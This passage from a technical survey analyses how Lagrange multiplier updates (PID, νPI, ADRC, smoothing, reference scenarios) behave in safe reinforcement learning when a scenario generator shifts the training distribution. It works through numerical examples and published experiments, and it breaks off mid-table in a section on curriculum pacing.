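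The amount of drift also depends on the learner, because the generator responds to the policy. Restarting the policy from random actions helps an agent forget outdated scenarios, but the generator may respond to the weaker agent by changing the scenarios sharply, which adds to the drift the restart was supposed to handle.

The third assumption at risk is that there is slack at every step. Regret and collision scores ignore the cost budget, so a scenario generator can remove the slack without its score reflecting this.

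However, the designer controls the generator and can limit how much it changes the distribution after each episode. If the limit is fixed at 0.01 in total variation distance, B can reach about 200 after 10,000 episodes and 20,000 after a million, so B/M stays at 0.02. If the limit shrinks as 1/(2k) after episode k, B can reach only about 10 after 10,000 episodes and 14 after a million. The bound on average violation then falls towards zero, provided that the slack remains and the best policy doesn't change too much either.

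If the designer freezes the generator, the results for fixed distributions apply again, including the existence of a correct λ and convergence with shrinking step sizes. These results hold for the distribution on which the generator stopped, so the designer would have to continue training under φ for the guarantee to cover the budget that matters. The proofs also don't bound how long λ takes to recover from the value it had when the scenarios stopped changing.

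## How far does PID control of the multiplier help?

PID control, which Stooke and colleagues proposed for the multiplier in 2020, is a faster update rule that may help λ recover sooner after the scenarios change. It sets λ from the current error, the accumulated error and the latest rise in cost. This removes most of the oscillation when the policy can respond to λ, but it helps much less when scenarios change quickly or when no policy can handle them.

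### The update, line by line

The designer chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The algorithm carries two numbers from one iteration to the next, the accumulated error I and the previous cost, and both start at zero. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Measure the per-episode cost and subtract the budget: Δ = cost − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost: ∂ = max(0, cost − previous cost).
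3. Update the accumulated error: I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the multiplier: λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store the cost for the next iteration.

I has a floor but no ceiling. The floor stops the agent from using low-cost episodes to offset higher costs later. The derivative term K_D ∂ is zero whenever the cost falls, so it resists increases in cost without impeding decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update.

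In this example, the cost budget is 25, K_P = K_D = 0.01, K_I = 0.001, the accumulated error is 100 and the previous cost is 30. If the next batch has a cost of 40, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.15, 0.115 and 0.10, so λ is 0.365. If the batch after that has a cost of 20, the terms are −0.05, 0.110 and 0, and λ drops to 0.06. The standard multiplier would have gone from 0.115 to 0.110.

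Such large moves in λ also affect the critic. Many implementations train one critic to predict reward minus λ times cost, so its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by training separate critics for reward and cost.

### Where the damping comes from

In Platt and Barr's notation, the proportional term changes the multiplier's rule from λ' = αg to λ' = αg + βg', where β is its strength. Substituting this into the equation for the policy gives

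x'' + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)x' + αg∇g = 0.

When the policy moves with velocity v, the new part of the friction contributes β(∇g·v)². This term is never negative, so it can remove energy from the oscillation but never add it. It is zero for any motion that leaves the cost unchanged, so it does not reduce instability in those directions.

A penalty on the squared violation, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian, adds the same damping. Stooke and colleagues point out that it also adds a term containing the curvature of g, which can have the wrong sign.

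In the linear model, the proportional term produces

y'' + ηK_P·y' + ηK_I·y = s''.

The spring is critically damped when K_P = 2√(K_I/η), which is the smallest K_P that stops it from oscillating. With η = 1 and K_I = 0.01, this is 0.2. The next table repeats the earlier example in which the severity jumps by 20, with the derivative term switched off:

| Iteration | Cost, standard | Cost, K_P = 0.2 | λ, standard | λ, K_P = 0.2 |
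|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 25 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 17 | 22 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 31 | 5 | 23 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 70 | 35 | 25 | 1 | 1.0 |

The cost now dips 2.7 below the budget instead of 20, then settles. λ immediately jumps to 5, five times its correct value, but it peaks when the violation is largest and falls as the violation shrinks.

PID control also helps when severity rises steadily by 2 per iteration. The cost peaks about 7 above the budget instead of 20, and λ peaks at 3.3 instead of 5. If the rise stops after λ has settled at 3, the cost dips to about 18 before recovering, so the policy doesn't freeze.

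The proportional term also counteracts a generator that responds to the agent's failures. The earlier generator raised the severity by 0.02 per iteration for each unit of excess cost, which was enough to make the swings grow. With K_P at 0.2, the generator would have to respond more than ten times as strongly to make them grow.

### Fast changes still get through

If the severity rises and falls smoothly at frequency ω (2π divided by the period), the critically damped multiplier passes on a share ω²/(ω² + ηK_I) of the swing to the cost. With the same gains as before, the shares are:

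| Period of the severity cycle (iterations) | Standard update | K_P = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 628 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 126 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 63 | Grows until λ hits its floor | 0.50 |
| 31 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With PID control, there is no longer a period of scenario change at which the multiplier makes the swings in cost larger than they would be with a fixed λ. But when the generator changes the scenarios every few iterations, the cost rises and falls almost fully with their severity. λ affects the cost only through the policy, which cannot adapt that quickly at this learning rate.

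### The experiments from 2020

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which hazards appear at random places in each 1,000-step episode. They added it to PPO and chose the gains by hand. The four main tasks were Goal for a simple point robot (cost limit 25), Button for a car (50), and both Goal (50) and Button (200) for a four-legged robot with 12 joints.

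For each task, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and compared K_P values of 0, 0.25 and 1, averaging four runs per setting. In all four tasks, the proportional term reduced constraint violation regret, estimated from the training episodes, across a wide range of K_I below 0.1. Above 0.1, the integral term was fast enough to dominate.

On the four-legged Goal task, adding a proportional term helped more than tuning K_I alone. Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against total violation for every setting. With the proportional term, they got combinations of high return and low violation that the standard update did not reach at any K_I they tried.

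The earlier example, in which a high gain made the weight on cost jump between its extremes, used the Button task with K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight was fairly steady, and the agent could learn from reward in every iteration. Both versions limited the cost, but only the one with the jumping weight lost much reward, which is good evidence that the damping matters.

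All of these runs used a fixed distribution of scenarios. The nearest thing to a disturbance was an increase in the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit and reduced the overshoot.

Raising the limit by 25 changes the error Δ exactly as easier scenarios that lowered the cost by 25 would. But it does not change the measured cost, so the derivative term does not respond until the policy takes more risks. A generator that changes the scenarios triggers the derivative term directly. Both changes also loosened the constraint, happened only once and did not depend on the agent.

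### The derivative term when costs fluctuate

If the derivative term responded to falls as well as rises, the linear model would become

(1 + ηK_D)y'' + ηK_P·y' + ηK_I·y = s''.

Derivative control acts like extra mass on the spring. With η = 1 and K_D = 1, it halves the effect of the generator's push, but it also halves the effects of the friction and the pull towards the budget. Stooke and colleagues find the same weakening in their general analysis and warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

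Their derivative term ignores falls in cost, which creates a different problem when the cost is noisy. Suppose the policy and scenarios stay the same, so the expected cost is constant, and each cost estimate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between successive estimates then has standard deviation √2·σ. Because only rises count, ∂ averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, and the derivative term adds about 0.56σ·K_D to λ on average.

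In the earlier driving example, σ was 2.1 when one scenario in ten was a cut-across and 3.5 when the generator raised the share to six in ten. With K_D = 0.1, the average addition to λ rises from 0.12 to 0.20. Noisier scenarios therefore raise the penalty even if the average cost stays the same.

The integral term I can compensate by settling at a lower value, but only while it is above zero. Suppose the agent's cost is 10 below the budget and I has reached zero, so the correct multiplier is zero. With K_P = 0.01, the proportional term subtracts 0.1, which cancels only half of an addition of 0.20. The agent's average penalty therefore stays at or above 0.1, however long training continues.

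Regular alternation has the same effect. The level-replay generator described earlier produced batches that alternated between costs of 15 and 40, so the cost rose by 25 on every second batch. With K_D = 0.1, this adds 2.5 to λ on each replayed batch, or 1.25 on average across all batches, although the policy is no riskier. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms in their experiments. Smoothing the cost before taking the difference would reduce the bias.

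### Noise and the proportional term

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, drop the derivative and average the error that goes into the proportional term. Their update, νPI, is

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)Δ

λ ← λ₀ + K_P ξ + K_I × (sum of all errors so far)

where λ₀ is the starting value and ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the average gives to the past. For an inequality constraint such as a cost budget, λ also has a floor at zero. With ν = 0, the rule is an ordinary PI controller.

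Comparing each error with the previous average shows how the rule avoids overshoot. With K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.01, ν = 0 and a previous error of 20, λ rises faster than under the standard update if the new error is above 20, and more slowly if it is between about 19 and 20. Below about 19, λ starts to fall, even if the agent is still far over budget. This is useful when the policy is improving, but when a generator briefly supplies easier scenarios, it relaxes the penalty on a policy that has not improved.

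Sohrabi and colleagues also prove that common momentum methods are special cases of νPI. Positive momentum, which speeds up ordinary minimisation, corresponds to a negative K_P, so it reduces damping. Giving the multiplier the same kind of optimiser as the neural network may therefore make the oscillation worse.

None of their experiments involves reinforcement learning, but two help show the trade-offs. In the first, they trained a classifier on census data with ten fairness constraints. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified fluctuations in the constraints and made the multipliers unstable, even though they measured each constraint on the entire training set. With ν = 0.99, the violation fell faster than under the standard update and training accuracy was higher (92.4% versus 89%). Both methods ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%.

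The second experiment used an image classifier with a limit of 30% on the share of active connections in each constrained layer. Under the standard update, the multipliers grew too large and the layers finished between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity. This resembles an agent that stays far below its cost budget. With νPI, no layer finished more than 1.7 points below the limit or 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Increasing K_P steadily reduced the overshoot, until the penalty became too weak and the network exceeded the limit.

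### Error that the policy could not correct

The proportional term prevents windup when it helps the policy correct a violation sooner, because less error accumulates. It cannot do this if the scenarios are beyond the agent's ability.

In the earlier example of caution lock-in, the cost stayed at 100 for 50 iterations and then fell to 20, and λ took 750 iterations to return to zero. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.063, the critical value for that example's gain of 0.001, raises λ to 8.5 by the end of the hard phase. When the cost falls, λ immediately drops to about 3.4, but it still takes another 687 iterations to reach zero. The accumulated error is the same as before, and the proportional term can offset only a small part of it while the agent is just under budget.

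A cap on λ doesn't necessarily shorten the recovery either. If the cap is 2 and applies only to the output, the integral term still reaches 3.75 in the standard version of this example. After the scenarios become easier, λ stays at the cap for 350 iterations while the integral term falls back to 2. Capping the accumulated error so that the integral term cannot exceed 2 shortens the whole recovery from 750 to 400 iterations.

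*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* instead replaces the accumulated error with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(Δ − I)

with w between 0 and 1. Unlike a sum, an average can never exceed the largest error in it. With w = 0.02 and K_I = 0.05, which give each new error the same initial weight as before, the integral term reaches 2.4 at the end of the 50 hard iterations and returns to zero after another 117.

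The disadvantage is that the constraint stays permanently violated. A true integral can hold λ at any value while the error is zero, but the weighted average goes to zero along with the error. If the correct multiplier is 1, K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.05, the cost has to stay 4 above the budget to hold λ at 1. Ding and Lavaei's dual regularisation has the same side effect for the same reason.

The paper's pseudocode also differs from this formula by replacing Δ − I with max(0, Δ − I), so I can rise but never fall. If a designer copied the pseudocode, one burst of hard scenarios would add a penalty that lasts for the rest of training. The researchers changed the integral because, they report, ordinary PID control still left oscillations in their off-policy algorithm. They tested the complete algorithm on two Safety Gym tasks with four runs each. That algorithm also has new critics and explores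 more cautiously, so its advantage over other algorithms can't be attributed to the weighted average alone.

Integral separation, which Peng and colleagues used to prevent overcaution, stops accumulation while the error is large. With a threshold of 50, the errors of 75 in the lock-in example would add nothing to I, and λ would fall as soon as the scenarios became easier. But suppose the hard scenarios are feasible and the agent needs a multiplier of 6 to handle them. With K_P = 0.063, the proportional term reaches 6 only at an error of 95. The error could stay above the threshold indefinitely, which would keep the integral switched off when the agent needs it. A large error can mean that the task is infeasible or that the penalty is too low, and the controller cannot distinguish these cases from the cost alone.

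Dual restarts, a more drastic option, set λ to zero as soon as the measured cost is below the budget. In Sohrabi and colleagues' image experiment, restarts prevented almost all the overshoot but left some layers up to 1.2 points over the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that noise or a temporary dip can trigger a restart by mistake. A generator that mixes easy and hard batches would trigger restarts constantly. If batch costs alternated between 15 and 40 and the gain were 0.001, λ would return to zero after every easy batch and never exceed 0.015.

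### An observer for the disturbance

A more elaborate approach is to estimate how outside influences are changing the cost and adjust λ to cancel them. Control engineers call this active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies it to the multiplier. The paper's stability analysis models the cost as

cost'' = f(t) − λ

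where f is everything that affects the cost apart from λ, including changes in the policy and sampling noise. The researchers describe this as a local abstraction and not a physical model. An observer maintains an estimate f̂, using only the measured cost and the past values of λ. If the model is right, the estimate follows the disturbance according to

f̂' = ω_o (f − f̂).

A larger observer gain ω_o makes the estimate follow the disturbance faster. For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω, the amplitude of the estimation error is ω/√(ω² + ω_o²) times that of the disturbance. The error is 10% when ω is a tenth of ω_o, 71% when they are equal and 99.5% when ω is ten times as large. As with PI control, slow changes are easier to cancel than fast ones.

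The method also replaces the fixed budget d with a reference r(t) that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If an untrained agent has a steady cost of 100, the budget is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per iteration, the reference is 80 after 10 iterations, 55 after 20 and 32 after 40. This prevents a large early error from driving up the multiplier. But the reference stays at the budget once it gets there, so a jump in severity later in training gets no gradual adjustment unless the designer restarts the reference.

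Combining the two parts gives the update

λ = (a + ω_o b)e + (b + ω_o)e' + ω_o a × (accumulated e) − r''

where e is the cost minus the reference, and a and b are gains that the designer chooses. Apart from the moving reference, this is a PID controller whose three gains are tied together by ω_o. The observer does not have a separate source of information that would show whether the policy or the scenarios caused a rise in cost.

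### What the ADRC guarantees assume

The paper's convergence result requires any disturbance that depends only on time to settle to a constant. An adversarial curriculum that keeps responding to the agent does not meet that condition. A second result requires only that f change no faster than some limit L_f. With suitable gains, the cost then ends up within L_f/(aω_o) of the budget.

To justify a finite L_f, the researchers add up the effects of policy change, sampling noise and movements of λ below its cap. The limit on policy change comes from the KL divergence, which measures how far an update moves the agent's action probabilities. The sum does not include changes in the scenarios. A designer could add them using the earlier bound, C_max times the total variation distance, if there is a limit on how much the generator changes the distribution per iteration.

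Even without a generator, the bound is too loose to predict much. In the paper's PPO and TRPO experiments, the target KL divergence was 0.02. With that target and a common discount factor of 0.99, the formula allows one update to change the expected cost by 40 times its largest possible value.

The observer gain must exceed a minimum that depends on how sensitive f is to the cost and its rate of change. The algorithm estimates these sensitivities during training from the largest ratio between successive changes seen so far. This ratio can become very large when the cost barely changes, and the estimates cannot decrease afterward. A single abrupt change of scenarios could therefore leave the controller with high gains for the rest of training, though the paper does not test this.

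### How much ADRC improved on PID

The researchers trained three simulated robots on four tasks with PPO, TRPO and two off-policy algorithms, using a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. They compared ADRC with the standard update and PID control. These are the PPO results for four of the twelve combinations of robot and task. The violation rate is the share of training episodes with a cost above 25:

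| Task | Violation rate: standard | PID | ADRC | Average cost: standard | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 90% | 85% | 50% | 84 | 69 | 34 |
| Car, Circle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 34 | 31 | 19 |
| Racecar, Goal | 81% | 72% | 47% | 54 | 49 | 30 |
| Racecar, Push | 58% | 71% | 47% | 36 | 50 | 29 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate and average cost on all four tasks, though its average cost was still above the limit on three. PID control was not reliably better than the standard update, and on Racecar Push it had a higher violation rate and average cost. The spread between seeds was wide, often 15 to 25 percentage points for the violation rate, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The PPO and TRPO runs used the same controller settings on every task, so PID might have done better with tuning.

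The abstract reports larger improvements, with reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match a comparison with PID on Racecar Goal using PPO, with one of ADRC's gains lowered to 0.01. However, a longer table in the appendix lists the same ADRC results under Car Push with TRPO. Against the PID baseline in that table, the reductions would be 47%, 48% and 30%.

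Other results also have conflicting labels. For both off-policy algorithms, the figures listed for Car Push in one table reappear for Car Goal in another, with the PID and standard results swapped. These entries therefore can't be used to tell which baseline was better.

A lower violation rate can also come from keeping the average cost further below its limit. On a hopping robot trained with TRPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39% under PID to 1%, but it also halved the average cost from 24 to 12 and reduced the average reward by a quarter. That looks more like an overly conservative policy than better control. On a swimming robot, ADRC cut the violation rate from 35% to 11% with an average cost of 21, and the reward increased, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

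The researchers also trained the swimming robot with added noise. At the highest noise level, ADRC's violation rate was 24%, still below PID's rate without noise, but its reward was about 65% lower than without noise. This experiment is weak evidence about an adversarial curriculum, because a scenario generator can push the cost up for many iterations in a row, while random noise has no direction.

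### Gains that suit one set of scenarios

ADRC sets its observer gain automatically, but it still needs tuning. On Car Push with PPO, its violation rate was 16% with the gain a at 0.1 and 86% with a at 1, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the standard update. Changing the reference's tightening speed from 0.1 to 0.15 raised ADRC's violation rate from 16% to 57%, but a speed of 0.2 lowered it to 12%. This irregular pattern probably reflects random variation between runs as well as the setting itself.

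In the linear model, a changing generator makes the gains harder to choose. If each unit of risk adds m units of cost, both the friction and the pull towards the budget are m² times as strong. The gains K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.01 give critical damping only when m is 1. If the generator moves to scenarios in which m is 0.25, the cost starts to oscillate again, with each peak or dip about 44% as large as the one before.

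The same proportional gain that damped the cycle in moderate scenarios causes overshoot in steeper ones. With m = 4 and a violation of 10, the proportional term adds 2 to λ. The agent then reduces its risk by 8, which lowers the cost by 32 and leaves it 22 below the budget after a single update.

Stooke and colleagues address the related problem of how large rewards are relative to costs. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the correct multiplier ten times as large, so every gain must also be ten times as large. They avoid having to change the gains by rescaling the cost part of the policy update to match the length of the reward part. On the Goal task for the point robot, training was then almost identical with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size. Without rescaling, the results differed widely.

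Rescaling adjusts throughout training, so it could help when a generator changes how much reward is available. But it does not make the cost estimate more representative of the target distribution φ.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) avoids the adaptive multiplier altogether. Its agent observes how much of its budget remains in the current episode, and once the budget runs out, a fixed penalty replaces the normal objective. Since no error carries over between training iterations, nothing can wind up when the scenarios get harder. However, the constraint is much stricter because it applies to every episode rather than to the average. The earlier agent, which averages a cost of 20 by incurring 200 in one episode out of ten, would fail it.

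## What does smoothing the cost estimate gain, and what does it hide?

A PID controller reacts to the latest cost estimate more strongly than the standard update does, so it also reacts more strongly to noise. Designers usually average the estimate over several iterations to reduce the noise. This makes λ steadier while the scenarios stay the same. Once a generator changes them, the average mixes costs from old and new scenarios, so it responds late to the change.

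### How noisy the input is

Stooke and colleagues ran 104 parallel simulators for 128 steps each per iteration, or 13,312 steps in all. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so about 13 finish in a typical iteration. If the per-episode cost has a standard deviation of 40, the average of 13 episodes has a standard error of about 11. The measured cost of a policy exactly on its budget of 25 would then fall below 14 or above 36 in about one iteration out of three.

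The cost estimate is also slightly out of date even before smoothing, because each simulator needs about eight iterations to complete an episode. If a generator chose the scenarios in this set-up, the episodes finishing now would reflect its choices from about eight iterations ago.

Noise affects the proportional term far more than the integral term. With K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.01, an error of 11 in one cost estimate changes the proportional term by 2.2 and the integral term by 0.11, while the correct multiplier in the linear model is 1. The integral also adds up successive errors, so positive and negative noise largely cancel. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth only the proportional and derivative terms, as does OmniSafe's version of their controller.

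*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a formal reason why the standard update can tolerate noise. Each update raises λ by at least the gain times the measured error, because the floor at zero can only add to the result. After K updates,

average measured cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (K_I × K).

If λ rises from 0 to 2 over 1,000 updates at a gain of 0.001, the average measured cost is at most 2 above the budget. This bound holds without smoothing and even if the scenarios change, but it covers only the average cost under the training distributions p_k.

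### The price of an exponential moving average

The usual smoother is an exponential moving average, which updates a running value m by

m ← b·m + (1 − b) × measured cost.

The coefficient b, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average forgets. An estimate from n iterations ago has weight (1 − b)bⁿ. If the noise is independent between iterations, adding up the squared weights shows that the average reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √((1 − b)/(1 + b)). The average age of the data is b/(1 − b) iterations, which is also how far the average lags behind a steady trend. Starting from a standard error of 11, the trade-off is:

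| Coefficient b | Remaining noise | Standard error | Lag (iterations) | Iterations to register half of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 100% | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 2.5 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 1.8 | 19 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 0.8 | 99 | 69 |

Stooke and colleagues used 0.95 for the proportional term and 0.9 for the derivative term. Sohrabi and colleagues used 0.99 in their fairness experiment, where the training data never changed and a long lag did less harm.

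For the derivative term, Stooke and colleagues also measured the rise in cost over 15 iterations instead of one. The difference between two successive raw estimates has a standard deviation of about 16, compared with about 3 for two smoothed estimates 15 iterations apart. A steady rise of 1 per iteration adds up to 15 over that gap, which makes it much easier to distinguish from noise. But the result describes the trend about 16 iterations ago, because the 9-iteration lag adds to half the 15-iteration gap.

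Smoothing the cost estimate largely fixes the bias that noise caused in the derivative term. The average amount this bias adds to λ falls from 6.2 × K_D to about 1.3 × K_D. When level replay alternates between batch costs of 15 and 40, the false rise on every second batch falls from 25 to 1.3. An even gap, such as 14 or 16 iterations, would remove this false rise completely once the average had settled.

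OmniSafe also starts the smoothed error at zero, so an agent that begins training 75 over budget has a smoothed error of only 3.75 after the first iteration. This makes the proportional term weakest at the start of training, when violations are often largest.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) also smoothed the error with a coefficient of 0.95 in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the extended version of their earlier study. They set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001, so for a steady error, the proportional term added no more to the multiplier than the integral term added in one iteration. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how smoothing affects a controller that depends on proportional damping.

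### How lag brings the oscillation back

The proportional term damps the cycle because it is largest when the violation is largest. Smoothing the cost estimate delays that response. In the linear model, where one cycle takes 63 iterations, an exponential moving average with a decay of 0.95 peaks about 10 iterations after the cost does, at less than half the height. By then the cost is already falling, and the late penalty pushes it further below the budget.

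When the severity jumped by 20 in the earlier example, a proportional gain of 0.2 cut the dip below the budget from 20 to 2.7. Smoothing the proportional term with b = 0.95 increases the dip to 16, which removes most of the benefit of proportional control, although the oscillation still dies away.

Smoothing does more damage when its lag is long relative to the cycle. With K_I = 0.0001 and K_P = 0.02, the standard update has a cycle of 628 iterations, and the same smoothing deepens the dip only from 2.7 to 4. Stooke and colleagues still saw strong damping with a lag of 19 iterations, which suggests that their cycles were much longer than the lag. A designer who raises the gains to follow a fast generator shortens the cycle, so the same lag does more damage.

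Smoothing the input to the integral is riskier because it adds lag, and in the frictionless model any lag there makes the oscillation grow. At b = 0.9, each cycle is more than five times as large as the one before, until λ hits its floor. Even with the curved reward, a lag of just over two iterations cancels all the friction.

Some software introduces this kind of lag by default. SafePO, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates λ with the Adam optimiser for "a smooth update", according to its documentation. Adam follows a moving average of recent gradients, usually with a coefficient of 0.9, and rescales each step by their typical size. The gradient for λ is the error in cost, so Adam averages the input to the integral.

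Sohrabi and colleagues tested Adam and several other optimisers on a small classification problem with known correct multipliers, tuning each optimiser to match those values as closely as possible. Every optimiser classified the training data perfectly, but only νPI converged to the correct multipliers. Adam, momentum and plain gradient ascent kept oscillating.

Logging code can also add lag. OmniSafe's standard Lagrangian version of PPO takes its cost estimate from the training logger, which can average a metric over a window of recent values. If the episode cost has a window of 100 episodes and 20 finish per iteration, the multiplier responds to an average over five iterations. Lengthening the window to get a cleaner plot would also change how the multiplier behaves.

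### Real changes in cost

In the driving example, the policy's expected cost jumps from 15 to 40 when the generator raises the share of cut-acrosses from one in ten to six in ten. Ignoring noise and further learning, an exponential moving average with a decay of 0.95 does not exceed the budget of 25 until the tenth iteration after the change. If the generator later returns to one in ten, the average stays above 25 for another 17 iterations. The proportional term therefore reduces the penalty during the first delay, when the policy is over budget, and adds to it during the second, when the policy is within budget.

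The same delay applies if the policy itself has become reckless, and smoothing makes either change look like a gradual trend.

A moving average also mixes costs from scenarios that the generator never supplied together. With b = 0.95, about 60% of the weight belongs to estimates more than ten iterations old. If the generator replaces all its scenarios every ten iterations, most of the average comes from scenarios that are no longer in training, and those costs were measured on older policies.

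Enough drift makes the smoothed estimate less accurate than the raw one. If the cost rises by 1 per iteration, the average with a coefficient of 0.95 trails it by 19, while the raw estimate has a typical error of 11. The two are equally accurate when the drift is about 0.6 per iteration. At a drift of 1, the best coefficient is about 0.74, which gives a typical error of 5. The designer would need to know the drift in advance to choose that coefficient. The disturbance observer in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* has the same trade-off because it also averages past measurements.

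### A fixed set of reference scenarios

A different approach is to prevent changes in the scenarios from affecting the multiplier. The designer could do this in several ways, some of which may have precedents elsewhere in constrained reinforcement learning, but no known experiment has tested any of them on a multiplier under an adversarial curriculum. The numbers below are hypothetical examples of how they would work, not experimental results.

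The most direct option is to draw a reference set of scenarios from the target distribution φ, run the current policy on it at regular intervals, and update λ only from those episodes. The generator still determines the training scenarios, but in the linear model its push s'' disappears from the equation for the reference cost, leaving only the oscillation that also occurs on a fixed task. Infeasible training scenarios also can't wind up λ unless they are in the reference set.

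Running 50 extra reference episodes of 1,000 steps each takes almost four times as many steps as one of Stooke and colleagues' iterations. Running them only every ten iterations adds 38% to the total number of steps, but λ then relies on older measurements, which adds lag.

A fixed set can also be unrepresentative. If 8 of the 50 scenarios happen to be cut-acrosses instead of the expected 5, the driving policy's reference cost is 18 instead of 15, and more repetitions do not correct this. Drawing new scenarios from φ each time removes the permanent bias but brings back the noise.

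The λ update also uses the reference cost, while the policy learns from training episodes. If the reference cost is 15 and the training cost is 40, λ falls even though the agent is far over budget in training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a physical robot. If φ contains a hazard that the generator no longer supplies, λ can keep rising while the agent has no training episodes in which to learn to avoid that hazard. Adding the reference episodes to the training batch would help with this.

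The supervised fairness experiment is the closest precedent among the studies above. Sohrabi and colleagues updated the multipliers using the entire training set but trained the classifier on batches of 512 examples. They suspect that some violation remained because different batches pulled the classifier in different directions. An adversarial curriculum could cause a larger mismatch because its training scenarios differ systematically from the reference set.

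### Correcting for the mix of scenarios

Reweighting avoids the extra episodes by multiplying each training episode's cost by φ(x)/p_k(x), the ratio of the scenario's probability in the target distribution to its probability in training. When cut-acrosses make up one in ten target scenarios and six in ten training scenarios, each cut-across episode gets a weight of 1/6 and each light-traffic episode a weight of 2.25. The weighted average is 0.6 × 60/6 + 0.4 × 10 × 2.25 = 15, the correct cost under φ.

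Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), roughly estimates how many equally weighted episodes would be as informative. In this example, 50 episodes count as about 24. If the generator raised the share of cut-acrosses to 95%, 50 episodes would count as only about 3, because nearly all the weight would fall on the few light-traffic episodes.

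Reweighting fails if φ includes scenarios that the generator never supplies, because their costs are never measured. New scenarios outside φ get a weight of zero, so they don't affect the multiplier. The designer also has to know each scenario's probability under both φ and the generator, which is difficult when an attacker searches for a new trajectory in every episode.

Keeping a separate average for each class of scenario requires less information. The algorithm could keep one average for light traffic and another for cut-acrosses, then combine them as 0.9 × light + 0.1 × cut-across. The estimate would then no longer shift just because the number of cut-acrosses in a batch changed. This includes changes due to chance, which gave that number a standard deviation of 2.1 in the earlier batch of 50.

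However, each class in training has to stay comparable to the same class in φ. If the generator finds more aggressive cut-acrosses and the average cost of that class rises from 60 to 90, the combined estimate rises from 15 to 18, even if the cut-acrosses in φ are no worse. An average also becomes outdated when its class disappears from training. In the earlier two-route example, the robot became reckless in hazard fields just as the generator stopped supplying them. A per-class average would stay at the old cost of 10 instead of rising to the new cost of 40, unless the designer made the generator supply some hazard fields in every batch.

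Giving each class its own constraint and multiplier, as Sohrabi and colleagues did for demographic groups, could stop one difficult class from raising the penalty everywhere. But it would also limit each class's cost, which is stricter than limiting the average.

### Larger batches and resets

Larger batches reduce noise without mixing in costs from older iterations. Stooke and colleagues would have needed about 520 episodes per iteration, 39 times as many as they used, to reduce the noise as much as a 0.95 moving average does. One of their 40-million-step runs would then have had about 77 iterations instead of 3,000, leaving far fewer chances to correct λ. If the generator updates once per iteration, it would also change less often, but each change would still have its full effect on the measured cost.

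Another option is to keep the moving average and restart it when the cost changes abruptly. With a standard error of 11, a single-batch test with a threshold of three standard errors, or 33, would usually miss a jump of 25. It would also raise about eight false alarms in 3,000 iterations, even if the noise were Gaussian. Comparing the mean of the last four batches with the earlier average would usually catch the jump, after a delay of four iterations.

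The designer can often look up when the scenarios were replaced in the generator's log instead of having to detect the change. Restarting the average at those times removes the outdated costs, but the next estimate has the full standard error of 11 again. Restarting also doesn't undo windup, because the accumulated error in λ remains. If the generator replaces a few scenarios in every iteration, there is no obvious time to restart, and the changes can add up to a large rise in cost even if each is too small to detect.

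## Can the generator be paced so that the learner stays within budget?

The remedies so far change how λ responds to the generator's scenarios without changing the scenarios themselves. A designer who controls the generator can also decide which scenarios it adds and how quickly. The best evidence for this approach comes from a generator that checks the agent's cost before moving on to new scenarios. This generator reduced violations during training, but nobody has shown that it also steadies λ.

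### Why a reward-driven curriculum leads into hazards

Koprulu and colleagues built Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG) on an earlier method, CURROT, which starts with easy scenarios and moves them step by step towards the target distribution φ. At each step, CURROT looks for the distribution closest to φ in which every scenario gives the current agent a return of at least ζ. It measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scenarios have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The new distribution must also lie within a distance ε of scenarios in which the agent has already succeeded.

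None of these conditions involves cost. In the safety-maze, the agent starts at the bottom left, φ places the goals along the top, and a hazard field lies in between. Suppose CURROT can choose between two new goals, with these hypothetical values:

| New goal | Distance from the target goals | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hazard field | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
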